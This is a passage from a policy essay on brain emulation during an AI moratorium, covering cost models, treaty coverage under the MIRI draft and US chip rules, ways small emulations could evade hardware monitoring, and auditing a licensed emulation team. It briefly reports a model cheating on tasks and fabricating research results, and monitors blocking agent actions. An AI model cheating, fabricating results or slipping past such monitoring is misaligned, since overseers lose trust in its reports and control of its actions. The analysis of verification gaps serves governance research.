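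Binder estimates that the scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years and $4 billion of equipment, while Dalrymple estimates 6 million microscope-years and $120 billion. Binder assumes that engineers can combine a very fast microscope with a newer method of preparing tissue. The fast microscope can't yet resolve enough detail to trace a brain's wiring, so the saving is still hypothetical.

Binder then asks how much it would help to spend money on emulation research now. Suppose the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, so the chance that it's still in force after t months is e^(−ht). Emulations take T months to build, and early spending makes them arrive D months sooner. The spending makes a difference only if the moratorium lasts until the earlier date and collapses before the later one. The chance of that is

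V = e^(−h(T − D)) − e^(−hT) ≈ hD × e^(−hT)

when D is small. If the moratorium is very stable, h is close to zero and so is V, because the emulations would have arrived in time anyway. If it's very unstable, e^(−hT) is close to zero, because it will collapse long before they're ready. To find the best case for early spending, set the derivative with respect to h to zero:

D × e^(−hT) × (1 − hT) = 0, which gives h = 1/T

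Putting this back into the formula gives a maximum of D/(eT). Binder takes T as 12 months and estimates that $100 million spent now would save 0.3 months, or about nine days. D is so small because later AI would redo most of the early work. The maximum is then

0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

| Expected length of the moratorium | Chance it lasts 12 months | Value of arriving nine days sooner |
|---|---|---|
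| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 14% | 0.7% |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.9% |
| 2 years | 61% | 0.8% |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.2% |

Since the timing probably won't be ideal, Binder uses 0.3% instead of 0.9%. Binder then multiplies by a 10% chance that emulations are useful at all, a 10% chance that the world agrees to a moratorium in that case, and a generous ten-percentage-point cut in existential risk if they arrive in time:

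0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003

So $100 million would have about a 1 in 330,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Smaller sums would save more time per dollar. Binder estimates that $10 million would save half as much time as $100 million, and that $1 billion would save only about half a month.

### Testing the guesses

Binder gives no evidence for the 10% chance of a moratorium, but some emerged in 2026. In July more than 1,290 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 1*. Anthropic has also written that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, as The Decoder reports in *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

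In September the heads of both companies called for slower development. But Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules. Slower development also falls far short of a worldwide halt lasting a year or more. A 10% chance of such a halt therefore looks reasonable, and perhaps a little low. Raising the estimate to 30% would improve the odds for $100 million from one in 330,000 to one in 110,000, which is still very poor because the money saves only nine days.

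The 12-month estimate for the building time, T, is harder to defend because it assumes that AI can do nearly all of the neuroscience except the physical work. If governments paused AI before it could do that, T would be closer to Schons's estimate of decades. A moratorium has an even chance of outlasting T if its expected length is T/ln 2, or about 1.44 × T. That is about 17 months if emulations take one year to build, and about 29 years if they take 20.

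If governments paused AI after it reached that level, the project could use the same AI for alignment work instead. Binder's scenario therefore requires AI that people trust with neuroscience but not with alignment research. This is conceivable, because researchers can test a brain model on a mouse, while there may be no safe way to test a plan for controlling superintelligence. But this requirement makes the scenario narrower than the two 10% guesses suggest.

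Binder's formula also stops when the first emulation arrives, although the emulations would then need time to do their research. If they needed five calendar years, which is 25 subjective years at a speed-up of five, the moratorium would have to last 72 months in all. The greatest possible value of arriving nine days sooner would fall to

0.3 / (2.718 × 72) ≈ 0.15%

Moratoriums may not collapse at a constant rate. If a treaty came up for renewal in its twelfth month, and governments would renew it only if they could see a working emulation, nine days could matter a great deal. Spending $100 million in the hope of such a coincidence would be unwise, but a project already close to finishing would have good reason to hurry.

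### AI that already does research

Whether emulations would be useful depends partly on how much alignment research machine-trained AI can do. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September, estimates how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

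One percent of the world's chips would run 20 emulations. By comparison, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform.

The 26% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company relied partly on AI to rate AI's work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. But other evidence also suggests rapid improvement. In an internal test, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice held up 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Emulated researchers are supposed to contribute this kind of research judgement.

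AI has done less well when it has had to produce the main idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

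A moratorium that began in October might have frozen AI when it did a great deal of research under direction but struggled to match people's good original ideas. A person with such ideas would be very valuable, especially with thousands of agents to carry them out. But a biological person could also direct those agents, for a small fraction of the price of an emulation. And Claude's share of the work rose more than 26-fold in six months, so emulations would probably face much stronger competition from AI if a moratorium began in 2028.

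### Are emulations safer than AI?

Some supporters of emulation agree that a moratorium would be best, but prefer emulations to machine-trained superintelligence because an emulation would presumably think and act much more like a person. They would fund emulation research while campaigning for a moratorium. One critic shared this preference but thought emulations would give humanity only a few more years, because even the kindest person, made superintelligent and left running for millions of subjective years, might destroy everyone by accident. A supporter replied that greater intelligence should make such mistakes rarer, and that several different minds would be safer than one.

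Binder's speed limit makes the critic's scenario less urgent. At five times human speed, a million subjective years takes 200,000 calendar years. The danger would come from later emulations that were much faster and heavily enhanced, which a project could decide not to build.

Binder doubts the ranking itself, partly because small copying errors could change a person. Antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how they think. If engineers got the learning rules slightly wrong, the emulation might begin as the right person but slowly become like someone on a long course of an unknown drug. Binder thinks it quite possible that the result would be "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy would live in extremely strange circumstances.

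Binder also argues that developers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and have put far more effort into testing language models. They certainly have more practice with language models. According to Mint, Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 actions. Nobody has a similar record for an emulation. But engineers could read every variable in an emulation, just as they can in a language model. They would lack experience in interpreting those variables, and could gain some by studying emulated mice.

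All that practice hasn't made AI reliably honest. In June OpenAI acknowledged that its model GPT-5.6 sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results (Buntz 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). The evaluator METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 than in any public model it had tested before. An alignment project that used a researcher who invents results could do a lot of damage, however cheap the researcher was, so a demonstrably faithful copy of an honest person might be worth $40,000 an hour.

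Binder is therefore probably right to distrust the first emulations, which nobody will have observed for long. The argument is weaker against a copy that people have tested for years and found faithful, but that testing would use up part of the moratorium. At a speed-up of five, watching an emulation for ten subjective years takes two calendar years, twice as long as Binder allows for the whole building programme.

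Binder also sees little value in emulations that people trust for political reasons, since biological humans with AI tools could oversee AI more cheaply. That seems right for most oversight, but Shulman's treaty inspectors are an exception, because nobody can erase a biological inspector's memory of a secret laboratory.

### What would change the estimates

The price depends heavily on how much data is needed to represent each synapse. If it takes 200 bytes instead of 20, one emulation would require about 425,000 chips, more than one percent of the world's 2026 stock. If a much simpler model is enough, a small data centre might be able to run one. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main barrier to better models is a lack of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. Better data would therefore probably do more than faster chips to determine the price.

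Hardware with more memory per processor could also reduce the cost. In Binder's central case, the project buys 20,000 chips for their memory but needs only about 5,000 to do the arithmetic at normal speed. A machine with the same memory and only 5,000 processors could cost much less, but each processor would have to update four times as many neurons per step, which would limit the emulation to barely twice human speed.

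Researchers don't need to wait for a human scan to start testing whether synapses can be deleted. They could remove the weakest half of the connections from Shiu's fly model and see whether it still made correct predictions about feeding and grooming. If it failed, Binder's central price would look too low. If it succeeded, that would show that deleting synapses works for a few seconds of fly behaviour, but researchers would still need to test an animal that learns to see whether it works for longer.

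## Finding and stopping cheaper emulations through computer hardware

If Binder is right that an emulation needs at least 10,000 chips, it will be expensive and hard to hide, which would help anyone trying to enforce a ban on rivals. No law restricts emulations, but governments and AI companies have begun to limit large collections of AI chips, or to propose such limits. These measures would probably work well against faithful emulations but badly against the cheapest, least human ones.

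### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would run it through an Executive Council on which each has a veto, and other countries would join later.

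The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only techniques on an approved list.

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, or networked together, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. A cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory would also exceed the limit, regardless of its computing power. Countries would have 120 days to list these clusters and move the smaller ones into a manageable number of buildings.

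Inside those buildings, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared computations to check that the operators had described them honestly. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the operators would have to switch it off. Countries could also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site, which would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The draft allows up to 20 of these a year in each country.

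Every member of the Executive Council has to approve a challenge inspection, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by relying on both countries' intelligence agencies and by offering asylum to whistleblowers. If a country kept trying to build superintelligence, others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack its data centres.

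### Would the treaty cover an emulation?

Scher and colleagues define AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring abilities such as cognition, planning or learning, which clearly includes emulations. They chose broad wording so that researchers couldn't escape the treaty by inventing a new kind of AI, though they admit it may be too broad. The hardware rules are also broad enough to cover emulations. Brain simulations can run on machines without AI chips, as the mouse cortex simulation did on Fugaku, but the draft treaty gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a cluster that needs monitoring.

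The training rules are much less clear. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises an AI's parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Engineers who build an emulation from a scan measure its synapses instead of training them, but a faithful emulation's synapses change as it runs and learns. A lawyer could argue that this counts as training because a learning method is adjusting parameters, or that it doesn't because forming everyday memories isn't optimisation.

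Suppose the first lawyer wins. An efficient emulation does about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per subjective second, which is what 5,000 H100s can manage without their matrix circuits. It would reach the banned level after

10²⁴ / (3.4 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3 million seconds

or about five weeks of subjective time. Because the draft presumes that unauthorised development above its training limits aims at superintelligence, other countries could then treat the emulation as grounds for sanctions or even an attack. A frozen emulation, which can't learn, would never break the limit.

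If the second lawyer wins, the training rules apply to neither. Inspectors would find the emulation, confirm that nobody was training an AI, and might have to let it continue. Either result would be bad for the restriction, which is supposed to permit a few faithful emulations and ban the rest. To enforce it, a treaty would need a separate clause on models made from brain scans and models that imitate them. Distillation, at least, is clearly training, though a small enough run would be legal.

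The research limits could stop rivals earlier. Scher and colleagues would restrict work that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, and they mention in their notes that countries might later add connectomics and brain-inspired AI. Governments would interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Emulation research should be easier to police this way than AI research, because fewer than 500 people work specifically on emulation, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, compared with about 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies. However, the draft permits research for some uses, such as medicine, and a laboratory that maps brains to study epilepsy would learn much of what an emulation project needs to know.

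### The least human versions are the easiest to hide

Nobody seems to have published chip counts for cut-down emulations, but a rough calculation is possible. A full record of 170 trillion synapses, at 20 bytes each, fills about 42,500 chips of 80 gigabytes. Suppose a rival keeps only one byte per synapse:

(1.7 × 10¹⁴) / (8 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2,100 chips

One byte can hold little more than the strength of a synapse. The emulation would have to omit the variables needed for learning, so it would be frozen. Even one byte per synapse is optimistic, because the program must also keep track of which neurons each synapse connects, and identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. The 2,100 chips would also run Binder's brain model at less than half normal speed unless the rival simplified the neurons too.

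A much smaller version might be possible if it only had to do a person's work. On Carlsmith's estimate for Open Philanthropy, 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough. At 67 trillion operations per second for each chip, that takes

10¹⁵ / (6.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 15 chips

provided that the memory shrinks too. Fifteen chips hold 1,200 gigabytes. At one byte per synapse, that's room for 0.7% of the brain's synapses, so the rival would have to discard nearly all of the person's wiring or replace it with something more compact. If the rival distilled the emulation into an ordinary neural network, a single chip might be enough.

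| Version | Chips | Power for the chips | When authorities would register a cluster of about this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every synapse, with learning | 42,500 | 30 megawatts | Day 1 |
| Every synapse, one byte each | 2,100 | 1.5 megawatts | Day 10 |
| Cut to 10¹⁵ operations a second | 15 | 10.5 kilowatts | Never (just under the limit) |
| Distilled into an ordinary network | 1 | 0.7 kilowatts | Never |

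*The chip and power figures are original calculations for one emulation. The dates follow Scher and colleagues' timetable, counted from when the treaty takes effect.*

The faithful emulation needs a large building with its own power supply, which satellites can photograph. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000, and expect clusters with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The cheaper 15-chip emulation uses about as much electricity as a home charger for an electric car.

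The estimate of 15 chips is very uncertain. Carlsmith's estimate based on the brain's low-level mechanisms ranges from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, or from a fraction of a chip to about 1,500 chips. The 15-chip estimate also concerns only a brain's abilities, so an "emulation" of that size might share little with the person scanned except some skills and a manner of speaking. But an employer who wanted cheap work wouldn't mind, and competitive erosion favours this kind of version.

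Scher and colleagues consider lowering the limit from 16 chips to 8. That would make the 15-chip version illegal but no easier to find. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. In groups of 15, those chips could run about 6,700 to 67,000 emulations. At 20 challenge inspections a year, foreign inspectors would need more than 300 years to visit 6,700 sites, so the work would fall to local police, who might not want to find violations.

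Splitting up hardware also hinders emulations less than it hinders AI training. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, and the draft treats sites joined by fast connections as one cluster. But a hundred small emulations, each in a different basement, could work together by email. The draft also covers chips networked to perform a workload together, so it might make such a group illegal, but an inspector would have trouble distinguishing the group's messages from those of an ordinary company.

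Enforcement is more likely to work before the small version exists. Making one requires scanning a brain, which takes thousands of microscopes, and probably running a full emulation to produce the training data, which takes tens of thousands of chips. Inspectors could find that much equipment. They couldn't do much after a leak, because a 1,200-gigabyte model can be sent in under three hours at one gigabit per second. A full emulation, at 20 bytes per synapse, would take about ten months to send at that speed.

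### How well could anyone verify a ban?

Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now. One good precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. AI chips are also easier to control at the source than most goods, since one Taiwanese company makes around 90% of the most advanced processors and one Dutch company makes the machines that print them.

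Some methods designed to prevent AI training would also work on emulations. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so inspectors could require cables that are fast enough for running models but too slow for training them. An emulation spread over 20,000 chips has to exchange signals within microseconds, so these cables would probably stop it or make it very slow, but they would have no effect on a version that fits in two servers.

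The same people acknowledge that a small group developing a different kind of machine intelligence on ordinary hardware would be hard to detect. They think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, and that the second task may become impossible as AI improves. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft came out, Scher (2025) also says that benign and dangerous AI activity are difficult to distinguish. Because these people want the treaty adopted, their optimism about large data centres deserves some caution and their doubts about small clusters deserve more weight.

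Hardware locks might close part of the gap. The draft mentions locks that would make every new chip stop working unless several governments kept renewing its licence. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that robust on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop. Most AI chips last only a few years, so unlocked ones would gradually wear out. After that, even a single chip in a basement would need a licence to run. But an H100 is only 3 to 10 times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). If one H100 can run a distilled emulation, a few gaming computers might be able to as well, and locking all of those would be far more intrusive than anything in the draft.

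### The incentive to cheat

Suppose a government would gain G from secret emulations if nobody noticed, and would lose P if somebody did. If q is the chance of detection, cheating pays when

(1 − q) × G > q × P

For a 20,000-chip emulation, q might be 95%, so a penalty of just over 5% of the gain would deter the government. For a 15-chip version, q might be 10%, and the penalty would have to exceed nine times the gain.

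Secretly running an emulation also brings a larger gain if it is the cheaper kind. A faithful emulation costs at least $8,000 per subjective hour, so few governments would risk sanctions to have one do ordinary work. The fifteen chips for a cheaper one rent for about $30 an hour, much less than a senior employee costs. But the draft lets people keep using existing AI models, which already do a great deal of office work for less. A hidden emulation would be worth the risk only for work that those models can't do, so the temptation may be modest unless emulations turn out to be much better researchers or strategists.

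Countries might also refuse to join and then overtake those that did. MIRI replies that the treaty could work without every country, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could deter or detect violations elsewhere. This is convincing for anything that needs 20,000 new chips, but less so for a country that already has a few hundred old ones. A member leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its covered chips, though North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty suggests that a determined government might not comply.

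### The American rule on remote computing

One limit on chip use is already in force. For several years, Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy the most advanced American chips rented time on them in countries such as Malaysia. On 19 November 2026, the United States began requiring a licence for chips when the supplier knows they will serve such customers on a large scale. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls (BIS, 2026).

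According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies when a data centre gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts as 15,824 units, so the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 H100-equivalents

One faithful emulation at Binder's central estimate uses about 26 times the computing allowed under the licensing threshold. A Chinese company could not run it abroad on newly supplied American chips without a licence, because the rule depends on the customer and the amount of computing, not the software. But the company could run 50 of the 15-chip versions and stay below the threshold. The rule also does not restrict an American company that runs emulations at home.

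Lawyers have criticised the rule on other grounds. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority to regulate computing as a service, since the bureau had advised that such services fell outside its controls. The firm also sees signs of disagreement between government departments. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that the government now treats rentals as having been illegal since 2023, which surprised companies that thought they were following the law.

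### Amodei's proposed legislation

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
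- Outside evaluators would work within the companies, with access like an employee's.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

Nearly all of this concerns trained models. An emulation built from a scan has no training run to assess or block, so the law would cover it only if Congress defined "model" broadly. The embedded evaluators would be the most useful part for enforcing the restriction, because they could see what a project's emulations were doing.

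Critics disagree about whether the plan is too weak or too strong. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI with Senator Bernie Sanders, thinks slowing development is not enough. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the standards Anthropic holds up as an example "woefully inadequate". On the other side, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam's argument that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. That objection is even stronger against the restriction, because its officials would control the only permitted emulations.

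Legislation of this kind will be hard to pass. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House.

Common Dreams reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI have made less detailed proposals with fewer explicit limits. A rule that limits only what a single model can do would not address the main danger from emulations, which is that an operator could run thousands of copies of an emulation no smarter than a human.

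| Measure | Faithful emulation from a scan | Small distilled emulation |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Chip limits apply; training limits are unclear | Large training runs need approval or are illegal; running it on 16 chips or fewer is legal |
| US remote computing rule | Applies if the customer's headquarters are in a listed country | Applies only to more than about 50 at once (at 15 chips each) |
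| Amodei's proposals | Probably exempt without a broader definition | Covered only if its training counts as advanced |

### An exemption for the licensed team

Under the MIRI draft, a project with permission to run emulations would need several exemptions. The head of the treaty's technical body can allow larger training runs for purposes such as safety evaluations, and could use that power for the project if learning in an emulation counted as training. The project would also need permission for brain research if treaty members had restricted such research. The United States or China could veto either decision, so both countries would have to accept the choice of people to emulate.

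There are small precedents for exempting a use instead of a user. The American rule doesn't require a licence for systems that recommend products to shoppers, as long as the company reports them, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Anthropic bars its most advanced new models from research on future models for 14 days after training, but Freedom Bunker reports that safety work is exempt. Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work, and a rival government would not accept an emulation project doing the same.

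Rivals would worry first about the hardware. At Binder's central estimate, twenty emulations need 400,000 chips. On Scher and colleagues' figures, a cluster of that size could exceed the threshold in their ban on large training runs in about 42 minutes. If the host country seized the building, it would have one of the best places in the world to train a dangerous AI.

The project could reduce this risk by using chips without fast matrix circuits, since a brain model can't use those circuits anyway. Training would then take about 30 times longer. A run of 10²⁴ operations would still finish within a day, but a run a thousand times larger would take more than two years instead of a month, which would give other countries time to respond. The chips would have to be specially made, and someone would have to check that all 400,000 matched the approved design.

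### Checking what the team works on

Rivals would also want to know that the licensed emulations were doing alignment research and not designing weapons or better AI. One of the draft's methods, repeating declared computations, suits emulations well. The operators would save each emulation's state every hour and record everything it saw and heard. Inspectors could then rerun a chosen hour on a machine they controlled and check that the emulation ended in exactly the same state.

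If the operators secretly ran something else 1% of the time, a random sample of 300 hours would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those hours (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At $40,000 an hour, rerunning the sample would cost $12 million. The software would have to produce identical results every time, which programs spread over many chips often don't, because they may add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. In a chaotic system such as a brain, those differences would soon grow. Programmers can force a fixed order, but that usually slows the program somewhat. Rerunning an hour would also make a possibly conscious person live through it twice.

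A successful check would show that the declared emulation had run on the declared inputs, but not what the emulation was thinking about. To learn that, auditors would have to read its notes, watch its experiments and question it, which Binder's low speed limit would make easier. Twenty emulations that run at five times human speed and work half the time produce 1,200 hours of work a day. About 150 auditors, each working eight hours, could follow all of it as it happened. At Salamon's speed-up of 1,000, the same emulations would produce 240,000 hours of work a day and need 30,000 auditors.

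Even auditors who read everything would struggle to say which work was dangerous. A researcher who wants to know whether a training method makes models deceptive has to understand the method, and may also find a way to improve it. The project could give the emulations a small, separate group of metered chips for experiments and ask the auditors to approve each experiment. This would catch an attempt to train a powerful AI on the site, but not someone who took a good idea off the site and used it elsewhere.

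Controlling which results leave the building might therefore matter more than controlling the work inside it. If the project sent all its results to every member government at once, no government would gain a private advantage, and none would have much reason to steer the emulations towards other work. But every government would also receive any dangerous discovery. A joint panel could review the results first and hold back the most dangerous, though its human members would remember what they had read. Shulman's resettable inspectors could review the results without retaining any memory of them, if the governments trusted the inspectors.
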